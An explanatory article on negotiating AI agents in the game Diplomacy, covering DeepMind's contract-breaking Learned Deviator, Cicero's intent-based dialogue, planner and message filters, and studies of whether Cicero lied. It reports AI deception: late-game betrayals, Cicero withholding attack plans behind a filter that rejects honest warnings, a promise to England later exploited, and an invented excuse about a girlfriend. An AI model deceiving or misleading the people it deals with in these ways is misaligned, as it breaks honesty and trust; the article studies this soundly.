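The advantage is tiny. If the seven win rates add up to 100 percent, a lead of 1.7 percent means that the deviator won about 14.5 percent of its games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3 percent. The deviator gained about 0.2 percentage points compared with always keeping its word, or one extra win in roughly 480 games. Under Propose-Choose, it gained one extra win in about 800 games.

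Bachrach and Kramár say the agent keeps its contracts because of the sanctions. The earlier experiments support this, because constant cheating worked well against Baseline Negotiators, which never punish anyone. An agent tuned against those opponents would have had little reason to wait before cheating.

The breaches came late in the game, with an average of about a fifth of it left under Mutual Proposal and about a sixth under Propose-Choose. The victims usually still had time to retaliate, so the agent must have relied on them being too weak to do much, or on its own lead already being large enough.

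The Sanctioning Agents also made betrayal easier. They expected their partners to comply even when one of them was about to win, so an opponent that had kept every promise could still surprise them on turn 82. Backward induction would require Austria, for example, to see that Italy will soon have no reason to keep its word, and to guard Vienna before that happens.

### What counts as a turn?

It's unclear how many game years 82 turns represent. Human players order moves twice a year, in Spring and Fall. If only those phases count as turns, the breach at turn 82 comes in 1941 and the average game with a breach ends in 1951. But the DeepMind networks also choose actions when units have to retreat and when players add or remove units. A year can have five such phases, and if each counts as a turn, the breach comes in about 1917 and the game ends in about 1921.

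Either would be late by human standards. Anthony and colleagues used only the first ten years of each game when comparing their agents' behaviour with people's, to make the comparison fairer. The share of the game played before the breach is more informative than the turn number because it depends much less on how one counts turns.

### Did breaking contracts win those games?

The deviator won about 53 percent of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with about 14 percent overall. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the breach, because the thresholds select positions in which the agent is often already doing well. A player with a 0.50 chance of winning might win half of its games whether or not it cheats.

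The overall result helps distinguish between the two explanations. The Learned Deviator plays exactly like an honest agent in games without a breach, so its advantage must come entirely from games with a breach. If 5 percent of games had a breach, an overall gain of 0.2 percentage points would mean that breaches raised the winrate in those games by about 4 points. The table gives the same rough calculation for other frequencies under Mutual Proposal.

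| Share of games with a breach | Winrate in those games | Estimated winrate if the agent had kept its word |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 43% |
| 5% | 53% | 49% |
| 10% | 53% | 51% |

Kramár and colleagues say only that breaches occurred in few games. Under any of these assumptions, the agent would have won a large share of the same games without breaking its word. To test this directly, researchers could save each game just before the breach, continue it many times with the contract kept and many times with it broken, and compare the results.

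### How reliable is the small advantage?

The advantage may be even smaller than it looks, because the team tested many threshold pairs and picked the one with the highest winrate, which probably did well partly by luck. Measuring that pair's winrate again in new games would remove this bias.

The estimated gain of 0.2 percentage points is so small that it could be luck. If every game had a single winner, the margin of error for 40,000 games would be about 0.35 points either way. Draws and additional games would reduce the error, but probably not enough to settle whether the gain is real. The advantage was positive under both protocols, but this is weak evidence because picking the best result from a grid tends to produce a positive number each time.

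An agent with very high demands would also never break a contract, so it would do exactly as well as the Sanctioning Agents. A wide enough search should therefore find an agent that at least ties with them, however harsh the punishment.

However, the search covered only one simple kind of deviator. An agent that considered more than two features, or could resume keeping its contracts after a breach, might gain more. The evidence that constant cheating loses to a majority of Sanctioning Agents is much stronger than the evidence about how much an occasional, well-timed breach can gain.

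### How can an agent keep 99.8 percent of its contracts and still betray someone?

An agent that keeps 99.8 percent of its contracts breaks one in 500. If it makes 100 contracts in each game, it breaks an average of one every five games, and that broken contract might decide the game in which it occurs.

The percentage of contracts kept gives every contract the same weight. But many contracts are easy to keep, for instance because an attack on the partner would have failed anyway, while keeping others means giving up a real opportunity. If Italy keeps 99 easy promises and then breaks one to Austria by taking Vienna at the decisive moment, its record is still 99 percent, despite the harm to Austria.

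It would be more useful to know how often the agent keeps its word when φ is large. The Learned Deviator's design largely determines this. When φ is above its threshold, the agent keeps its contracts until ψ is low enough, then stops being honest for good. A partner can't learn this from a series of kept promises, because the agent behaves the same way until the right position appears.

### When do people stab their allies?

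Diplomacy players call a surprise attack on an ally a stab. Kramár and colleagues note that people, like the AI agents, sometimes keep their promises until one crucial breach late in the game, and they cite *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of online Diplomacy games. They suggest that the similarity arises because the game rewards players for breaking agreements when the victim can't easily respond.

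People can also time a stab within the year. Centers change hands only at the end of Fall, so if Italy enters Vienna in Spring, Austria can use the Fall turn to force Italy out and keep the center. If Italy enters in Fall, it gains the center at once, and Austria may have to remove a unit before it can move again. A Fall stab brings a quicker gain and leaves the victim less able to retaliate.

The number of centers within reach matters too. Suppose Italy has 15 centers. If it takes one from Austria, it has 16, an angry neighbour, and several other opponents with reason to unite against it. If it waits until it can take three in the same Fall, it wins before anyone can respond. So a player trying to win alone has reason to stay loyal until it can take all the centers it needs at once.

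### Two allies and a shared draw

Two players can also agree to eliminate everyone else and share a draw. Whether this agreement lasts depends on how much a draw is worth to them. Suppose a win scores 100 points and the survivors of a draw split 100 points equally, so two allies get 50 each.

Italy considers stabbing its last ally for an outright win. If the attempt fails, a third player survives and Italy gets a three-way draw worth 33 points. The attempt then pays if its chance of success is above one quarter, because

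0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 50

If a failed attempt would instead let another player win, Italy would get nothing from failing, so it would need a chance of success above one half to justify trying. A player who cares only about a solo win should try at any chance above zero, once waiting can't improve the odds. Before joining a two-player alliance, it therefore helps to know whether the partner would be satisfied with a draw.

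### Fixed final years and scoring rules

Tournaments often need to end games on time, but publishing the final year brings back the problem of a known last turn. The gain from a stab on that turn depends on the scoring. Suppose that before the final Fall turn France has 11 centers, Italy 10, Austria 8 and Turkey 5. Italy can take two undefended centers from Austria and finish with 12.

| Scoring rule, out of 100 points | Italy's score if it keeps its word | Italy's score if it stabs Austria |
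|---|---|---|
| Survivors share equally | 25 | 25 |
| In proportion to centers | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| In proportion to the square of each player's centers | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| The player with the most centers wins | 0 | 100 |

Italy gains nothing by stabbing Austria if survivors share equally, but it has a lot to gain if the player with the most centers wins. The rules of play are the same under both scoring systems, and Austria can't retaliate under either.

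Anthony and colleagues used the proportional rule for the draws that ended their training games so that agents would try to survive even with little chance of winning. As a side effect, training gave the networks some reward for late captures that couldn't lead to a win, because each extra center was worth about 3 points in a draw.

A tournament organiser who wants promises to last longer can score draws equally or conceal the final year. Concealing it works less well if players know the possible dates. Suppose the game will end after Fall 1907, 1908 or 1909. Anyone who reaches Fall 1909 knows it is the last turn, so backward induction can start there. If the organiser instead decides by chance each year whether the game ends, as DeepMind did in training, players can't time a stab for a known last turn, though they may still stab each other when somebody gets close to 18 centers.

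## How does Cicero tie its messages to its planned moves?

Meta's Cicero chooses its orders first and then writes messages in ordinary English that fit them, whereas DeepMind's honest agents first agree on a contract and then choose orders that it permits.

Cicero has three main parts. A planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves, a language model turns the plan into messages, and a set of filters discards bad messages. The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, so the plan can change many times before the players submit their orders.

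### Intents

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters. The Meta team took a model trained on text from the internet and trained it further on games from the website webDiplomacy. The team had 125,261 games, and 40,408 of them included conversation, for a total of about 12.9 million messages.

A model that only imitates these messages can write plausible Diplomacy messages, but they have no connection to what Cicero is about to do. The team therefore gave the model an additional input, called an intent, that lists planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

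Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the actions its sender and recipient would most likely take, on this turn and the next few, if nobody wrote anything more. In training, the model learns the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *y* is a message, *x* is the situation in which someone wrote it (the conversation so far, the board and recent orders), and *z* is its intent. During a game, the planner supplies *z*, so it can control what the model writes about.

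### Why the moves actually played make bad labels

To train this model, the team needed an intent for every human message. The game records contain messages and orders, but not what the players meant to do when they wrote.

Labelling each training message with the orders that the two players eventually gave would be the simplest solution, but it would teach the model to write false promises. Suppose Italy promises to support Austria's attack on Munich and then takes Vienna. The promise would be labelled "Italy takes Vienna". A model trained on many such examples would learn that players who are about to take Vienna offer help with Munich, so it would make the same false offer when its own planned move was to take Vienna. Honest messages can cause the same problem, because a player may mean a promise and change plans later in the turn.

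The team wanted each label to match the content of the message instead. It produced the labels and trained the model in four steps:

1. It looked for turns in which somebody had probably lied. An early dialogue model, which had no intents, estimated how likely each player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team removed the 5 percent of turns where such complaints were most likely.
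2. It trained an "intent model" on the remaining turns to predict players' orders from the board and their conversation. Most players in these turns had done what they said, so the model learned to take promises at face value.
3. It used the intent model to label every message in the full collection. The model saw the conversation only up to the message in question, followed by invented messages in which both players wrote "I've entered those orders." It therefore predicted orders as if the negotiation had just ended in agreement.
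4. It trained the dialogue model on the messages and their labels.

Italy's false promise can stay in the dialogue model's training data, because its label is now "Italy supports the attack on Munich". So the model learns to write that promise when the planned move is to give that support.

Complaints are only indirect evidence of lying, because players may complain about an attack that broke no promise and may not mention a lie that did no harm. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, tested the finished labels on 194 messages whose proposed orders they had written down by hand.

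| Version of the intent model | Labels that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Trained first on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| Invented agreement messages added | 93% |
| Probable lies removed as well | 97% |

Removing probable lies helped less than either of the other two changes, but it still cut the remaining errors by more than half.

### How the planner treats a promise

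The planner starts with an imitation model, which predicts what a human in each player's position would do, given the board and the conversation. The team calls this prediction the anchor policy.

The imitation model is easy to fool. In one example from Brown and colleagues, it gave a 94 percent chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85 percent chance. In human games, people rarely write such messages without an agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as proof of one. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) points out that a player could use the same trick to get an agent to move a unit out of Paris, even if the move was an obvious blunder.

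To correct for this, the planner also considers what each player would gain. It uses a method called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for games without communication. The method assumes that each player *i* chooses the policy π<sub>*i*</sub> that maximises

*U*<sub>*i*</sub> = *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(π<sub>*i*</sub>, π<sub>−*i*</sub>) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ τ<sub>*i*</sub>)

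Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π<sub>−*i*</sub>, and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the anchor policy. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ) = sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) × log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

It is zero if the two policies are the same. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human-like play.

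Let *Q*(*a*) be the expected score from action *a* against fixed policies for the other players. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase *U*, so the marginal benefit *Q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)] − λ must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>

where ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1. If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds against that action become about 2.7 times what they were under the anchor policy.

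Suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and Italy has promised to support Austria's attack on Munich. The table shows what the formula predicts for three values of λ, using invented anchor probabilities and scores for Italy.

| Italy's action | Anchor policy after the promise | Italy's expected score | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the attack on Munich | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
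| Take Vienna | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The planner predicts that Italy will do what a human would probably do after making such a promise if λ is large, and that Italy will take Vienna anyway if λ is small. The promise changes the prediction most when λ is between these extremes. If Italy had promised nothing, and the anchor policy gave the three rows probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the predicted chance of an attack on Vienna at λ = 0.03 would be 80 percent instead of 46 percent.

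Cicero predicts a player's moves without classifying the player's messages as true or false. A promise changes the prediction a lot if keeping it would barely hurt the player who made it, and much less if that player would gain by breaking it.

Italy's scores also depend on what Austria does, so the planner can't apply the formula only once. It repeatedly calculates each player's policy against the others' average behaviour in earlier rounds of the calculation, then averages the results. Jacob and colleagues proved that this converges to an equilibrium in which every player does as well as possible, counting the penalty. In their tests on Diplomacy without communication, λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, the method played better and predicted people better than search with no penalty.

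Cicero uses six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, because it may face both players who do what they have said and players who mainly pursue their own advantage. It also adjusts these values to the position. It analyses each opponent separately, using only its own conversation with that player. If Italy privately tells Austria about a plan, the planner shouldn't predict that France will react to it.

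### How much does a promise affect Cicero's own orders?

Once it has predictions for the other six players, Cicero draws up a shortlist of up to 35 actions for itself and chooses the one with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a human who had held the same conversations would choose action *a*. If Cicero has promised to support an attack, a human in its place would be more likely to do so, and τ for that action goes up. Apart from the choice of shortlist, this is the only way in which a promise directly favours the promised orders.

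The effect is small. Suppose Cicero is now playing Italy and has promised to support Austria, and the anchor policy again gives a probability of 0.80 to supporting Austria and 0.10 to taking Vienna. The advantage of keeping the promise is 0.003 × log(0.80 / 0.10), or about 0.006. Taking Vienna is worth 0.06 more in expected score, about ten times as much, so Cicero takes Vienna. Even if the anchor policy made the promised action 100 times as likely as the attack, the advantage would be only 0.014, about a tenth of an average player's score of 0.143.

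Cicero is slightly more reluctant to depart from an agreement than DeepMind's Conditional Deviator, which breaks a contract for any estimated gain. Cicero may also estimate the consequences better, because its value function comes from games it played against itself while staying close to human habits. Its team explained on Reddit, posting as MetaAI_Official, that agents trained without human data fail to anticipate behaviour such as retaliation.

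However, those training games contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. So Cicero's value function, like DeepMind's, has no input for promises and can't estimate how much more an attack will anger people if the attacker had promised peace. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

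This limitation is also a reason for making the messages honest, because an agent can lie well only if it can tell when a lie is worth the damage. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, one of Cicero's developers, as writing that the team abandoned deception partly because the agent "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

### What Cicero asks its partner to do

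An intent also includes actions for the recipient. For its own half, Cicero always uses the action it currently plans to take. For the recipient's half, it looks for an action that would help Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly accept.

An action for the recipient qualifies if two models each give it at least a tenth of the probability of their most likely action. One model is the planner's prediction of the recipient's moves, and the other predicts what people would propose at that point in the conversation. Cicero then chooses the qualifying action that is best for itself. For example, suppose Cicero is Austria, plans to attack Munich, and is about to write to Italy. All the values in this example are invented.

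| Italy's action | Planner's prediction | Likelihood as a human proposal | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the attack on Munich | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Hold | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Move to Piedmont | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Abandon Venice to Austria | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Austria would most like Italy to abandon Venice, but that action falls below the cutoff of 0.04 in both columns. Of the remaining actions, support for the attack is best for Austria, so Cicero asks for that. If no action qualifies, Cicero uses the action people would be most likely to propose.

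Cicero's planner takes the recipient's interests into account only by giving a low probability to actions that would hurt the recipient. Unlike DeepMind's negotiators, which use the Nash product, it doesn't look for a fair division of the gains.

The intent also covers the next turn, but to save time, Cicero fills in those moves with a model that imitates people instead of using the planner. So if Cicero offers to help Italy next year in return for support now, the offer reflects what a human in its position would probably plan. The planner hasn't calculated whether Cicero would benefit from following through.

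### Filters

The language model's messages don't always match the planned moves it is given, and they sometimes contain mistakes about the board. Cicero therefore checks each candidate message before sending it.

One group of filters detects nonsense. The team made faulty versions of human messages, for instance by swapping place names or by masking words and having a weak model fill the gaps, and trained 16 classifiers to tell them from the real ones. Together, the classifiers rejected 53 percent of the candidate messages in Cicero's tournament games. Simpler rules block insults, repetition and talk about subjects Cicero has no information on, such as time zones.

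Another filter checks whether a message fits the plan. A model that predicts orders from conversation estimates how likely Cicero's planned action is before and after the message. If the message lowers that estimate by more than half a percentage point, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and plans to take Vienna, a message saying that Vienna is safe would make the attack look less likely, so the filter should block it.

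Brown and colleagues tuned this filter on 1,013 messages, of which experts had marked only 20 as contradicting the plan. It caught 13 of those 20 (65 percent) and blocked 24 percent of the other messages. A substantial minority of contradictions can therefore get through, although 20 examples are too few to give a precise rate.

Honesty creates a different problem when Cicero plans an attack. A truthful message to Austria might be "I'm taking Vienna this turn", and Austria would then defend the city. To prevent this, a third kind of filter estimates how much each message would help or hurt Cicero:

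1. The language model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, the planner predicts what the recipient would do after reading it.
3. Cicero calculates its expected score if it carries out its current plan against that response.
4. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random.

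The team set these limits so that the filter would intervene about 15 percent of the time. Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages, and when they had a preference, they favored the accepted ones 62 percent of the time.

When Cicero is about to attack, a warning to the victim may fail the filter for leaks because it lowers Cicero's expected score, and a false reassurance may fail the filter for contradictions because it conflicts with the plan. The messages most likely to pass both filters are about something else, and Cicero can also send nothing. MetaAI_Official confirmed on Reddit that Cicero might withhold details of its plans from a player it had decided to attack.

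### One exchange, three answers

Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has asked England, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggested that England could then concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The team gave Cicero three different replies from England to see how its plan would change.

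| England's answer | What the planner concludes | Cicero's new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea, with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it expects France to stab it | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
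| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both places would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

If England agrees, its answer becomes part of the conversation, so the imitation model gives a higher probability to an English withdrawal. The planner also considers whether withdrawing would be good for England, and puts the probability at 85 percent. If England is leaving, France does best to send its fleet back and use its armies elsewhere, so these moves become Cicero's half of the next intent. The planner supplies an English move for the other half, and the language model writes several replies. A reply that accepts the truce makes the French withdrawal look more likely, so it passes the check against the plan. Cicero sends it and then plans again.

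Now suppose Germany writes a minute later and offers to help France take Edinburgh. The planner runs again with this message, and the best plan may now be to attack England. Cicero was honest when it accepted the truce, but England can't know that the plan has changed. Any new message to England should fit the new plan, although the filter against leaks will probably reject a clear warning. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits its latest plan, and England may have moved its fleet out of the way because of a message that no longer matches that plan.

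### What Cicero is committed to

The design therefore commits Cicero to the fairly narrow rule that a message about the current turn should match the orders Cicero is planning when it sends the message. Cicero can later change the plan without telling anyone.

Cicero followed even this rule only approximately in fast games. It took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and players often wrote to it faster than that. The team used a separate machine for the conversation with each player and let only that player's messages interrupt it. If Russia wrote while Cicero was composing a message to Austria, Cicero finished the message without considering Russia's. It also reused an intent for several messages in a row if it had received nothing new.

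According to MetaAI_Official, the models in Cicero that read the conversation usually see only the last few turns. A promise made before then can't affect Cicero's orders, even through the small term in its choice of action, but a human partner may still remember it.

Cicero bases its messages on the orders it has planned, so it should promise Austria support only when it plans to give it. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator signs contracts without first choosing its orders, so it can sign one that it will break that same turn. But Cicero can always change its orders after sending a message, while DeepMind's Baseline Negotiator must keep to a contract once it has signed.

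### Did the messages match the plans?

The team tested the intents by comparing three versions of the language model in 126 game situations. Two expert players rated the unfiltered messages.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Better than an average human's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
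| Conversation, board and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

When the model was given intents, 117 of its 126 messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 105 when it saw the board but no intent. The versions without intents still did surprisingly well. Many Diplomacy messages are vague or concern obvious moves, so they probably fit almost any sensible plan.

The raters were members of the research team who had chosen the situations because they found them interesting, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary positions. The raters didn't know which version had written which message, so they couldn't easily have favoured one. The percentages measure only whether a message matched the plan at the time, not whether Cicero later carried it out.

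### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, and each game ended after the game year 1908 unless someone had already won. The other players didn't know that one of their opponents was a program.

A winner took all the points; otherwise, players shared them in proportion to the square of the number of centers each held. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, more than double the 12.4 percent average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Nine people had higher averages, but six of them had played only once. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned language model has since outscored Cicero in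 games between programs.

The league result doesn't show how much the intents contributed, because the team tested Cicero without them only against other programs. Against six agents that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0 percent with intents and 35.5 percent without intents or filters. Those agents responded to how many messages they received and hardly at all to the content, and removing the filters let more messages through. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents made no clear difference. These tests therefore provide no evidence that honest messages win more points, but people may react to contradictions in ways that these agents don't.

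Conversation led Cicero to cooperate more with people. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders in the league with the orders it would have given before any talk that turn. They counted moves in which one player supported another's unit and that unit made the move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these per game, compared with about 2.1 if it had kept its original orders. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero still coordinated less often than its opponents, yet it outscored them by a wide margin. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later reached a similar view from 24 games with people, attributing Cicero's success mainly to its strategy.

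## Did Cicero keep its word?

Researchers have described Cicero's honesty in nearly opposite ways. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). Jonathan May, who helped run a new set of games against Cicero, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Both views have some evidence, partly because an agent can fail to keep its word in several ways and Cicero's design guards against only some of them.

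### Four kinds of dishonesty

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy, and Austria has asked for support for its attack on Munich.

| Kind of dishonesty | Example | Cicero's design |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what it doesn't intend | Italy promises support while planning to take Vienna | Tries to prevent it |
| Breaking a promise after a change of plan | Italy means to give support, then finds a better move | Permits it |
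| Withholding a hostile plan | Italy plans to take Vienna and stops writing to Austria | Encourages it |
| Lying about matters off the board | Italy blames its silence on a bad internet connection | Does little to prevent it |

Cicero's design protects most against false statements of intent, because Cicero writes its messages from its planned orders and then checks them against the plan. This protection is weakest when Cicero is planning an attack. People rarely announce hostile plans honestly, so such plans could be unlike anything the language model had seen in training, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out.

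The filters don't fully make up for this. The filter that checks messages against Cicero's plan missed about a third of contradictions in testing. The filter for strategic value won't stop a message that makes Austria feel safe, since that makes Vienna easier to take, and it tends to reject honest warnings instead. Brown and colleagues defend withholding such warnings by comparing Diplomacy to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a sensible player doesn't announce a move in advance.

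Cicero's statements about anything other than moves aren't based on a plan. Brown and colleagues found that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website, because people often mention these things in the training games. The team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but a list that short can't cover everything the model might make up.

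### What the makers claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim on Twitter. He wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", then added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind". Park and colleagues quote the first phrase without the qualification, which is quoted in *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

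The team gave the same account on Reddit, where MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind about its moves, but that it "does not intentionally lie". In these statements, the team claims only that Cicero means what it writes when it writes it, not that it will do what it has agreed to do.

A Meta spokesperson quoted in FinTech Weekly responded to Park and colleagues' criticism by calling Cicero "purely a research project" and saying its models were trained only to play Diplomacy. That may make any lies Cicero told less worrying, but it doesn't settle whether Cicero lied.

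### The plan against England

Park and colleagues' most serious example is one they call "premeditated deception". By their account, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea and then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied with England.

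Cicero makes a new plan after every message, so this argument is weaker for Cicero than it would be for a person. Cicero might have planned to support England when it wrote to England, then switched to the attack before it next wrote to Germany. The LessWrong post accepts that this is technically possible but rejects it as an absurd way to think about deception. The post also describes Cicero's first message to Germany as a question about which of them should advance on the North Sea, which is weaker evidence of a settled plan than an agreement would be.

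A sincere promise can itself give Cicero a reason to break it. In an invented example, Cicero plays France and promises to support England. Keeping the promise gives France an expected score of 0.18. Joining an attack on England gives it 0.14 if England guards against the attack and 0.24 if England doesn't. If the promise persuades England not to guard, attacking becomes the better choice.

| | Chance that England is on guard | Value of attacking | Value of supporting | Best plan |
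|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.18 | Support England |
| After England accepts | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Attack England |

France offers support because it plans to give it. The planner then uses the offer and England's reply to help predict England's moves. It now predicts that England will guard less against France, so attacking becomes the better plan. Cicero's bonus for orders that fit its conversations, about 0.006 in the earlier example, is too small to change the result. To England, this would look like a trap, although Cicero had no plan to attack when it made the promise.

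The messages can't show whether this happened. Cicero may instead have planned the attack all along and sent a false promise that its filters failed to block. A record of its plan when it wrote to England would show which explanation is correct.

The log is much clearer about what Cicero did after making the promise. It told Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him" and let England keep believing it. Even if Cicero first intended to keep the promise, it later withheld a hostile plan from England, which was relying on that promise.

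### The other examples

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area demilitarized, then soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Cicero abandoned the agreement, but this doesn't show what it was planning when it agreed. Park and colleagues add that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. One win is poor evidence that deception helped, since Cicero might have won with the same moves and fewer promises.

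In another game, Cicero played Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, and later attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Here too, Cicero later broke the agreement, with no sign of what it had planned when it agreed.

Cicero's explanation is harder to classify. Its planner does predict other players' attacks, so fear of Russia may have contributed to the decision. But the language model receives the planned moves without the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero couldn't properly control how it explained its own actions. The model probably wrote what people tend to write after a stab, so the explanation could be true only by luck.

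Cicero's statement in the last example is simply false. Its servers failed for ten minutes, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues, who credit the example to Cicero developer Emily Dinan, suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But the planner played no part in choosing the lie, and the list of blocked phrases was supposed to catch this kind of invention.

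Brown and colleagues caused the players' larger false belief, that all their opponents were people. They didn't tell players which games included Cicero, because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. They told the players afterwards.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Cicero's makers deny only that it lies intentionally, so a long series of sincere but broken promises could meet the definition without contradicting that denial. But "systematically" implies a pattern, and a few selected examples can't show how common the behaviour was.

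### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tried to measure whether Cicero kept its word, using 24 games that took more than 200 hours of human players' time. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero playing the other countries. The people knew that a program was taking part and had ten minutes per turn to negotiate. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and flagged any they received that they believed were lies.

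The team also wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it compared messages with orders:

1. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they were planning. For Cicero, the program recorded the planned orders behind its messages.
2. A language model translated each message into abstract meaning representation, a notation that sets out who is doing what. Annotators had translated 8,878 passages by hand, and the team trained the model on about 5,000 of them.
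3. The program checked the moves named in the messages against each player's final orders.

A player breaks a commitment if it promises an order and doesn't submit it. For example, Germany breaks one if it agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway instead. A player persuades another by suggesting an order that the second player hadn't originally planned but then submits. For example, England persuades Germany if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden at England's suggestion.

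| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word in less than 1 percent of its messages to people, about half the rate at which people broke their word to each other. It broke a larger share of its promises, because the message count includes greetings, questions and other messages that promise nothing. About half of the passages that annotators translated by hand mentioned no move. The published figures don't give the proportion of Cicero's messages to people that contained a specific promise, but if it was one in ten, Cicero broke about 8 percent of those promises.

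The detector was also unreliable. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with only 20 of those. It missed 8 others that the experts considered lies. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table, and the comparison between Cicero and people is sound only if the detector makes similar mistakes with both.

These figures miss some kinds of dishonesty. People often lied about relationships, for instance by welcoming an alliance they didn't want, and the detector can't compare such a lie with a specific order. It also can't count a warning that Cicero never sent. It does count promises that players made sincerely and later dropped, so the figures measure only whether players did what they said they would.

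### What the players believed

Players thought Cicero was less honest than the humans. They marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. In a survey, people agreed in 45 percent of responses that human players communicated transparently, and in 17 percent that the AI players did.

These suspicions are weak evidence against Cicero, because the players were bad at spotting lies. They admitted to telling each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five of them. Cicero's factual mistakes and sudden changes of plan may have looked like lies. Knowing that a program was in the game may also have made people more suspicious in general.

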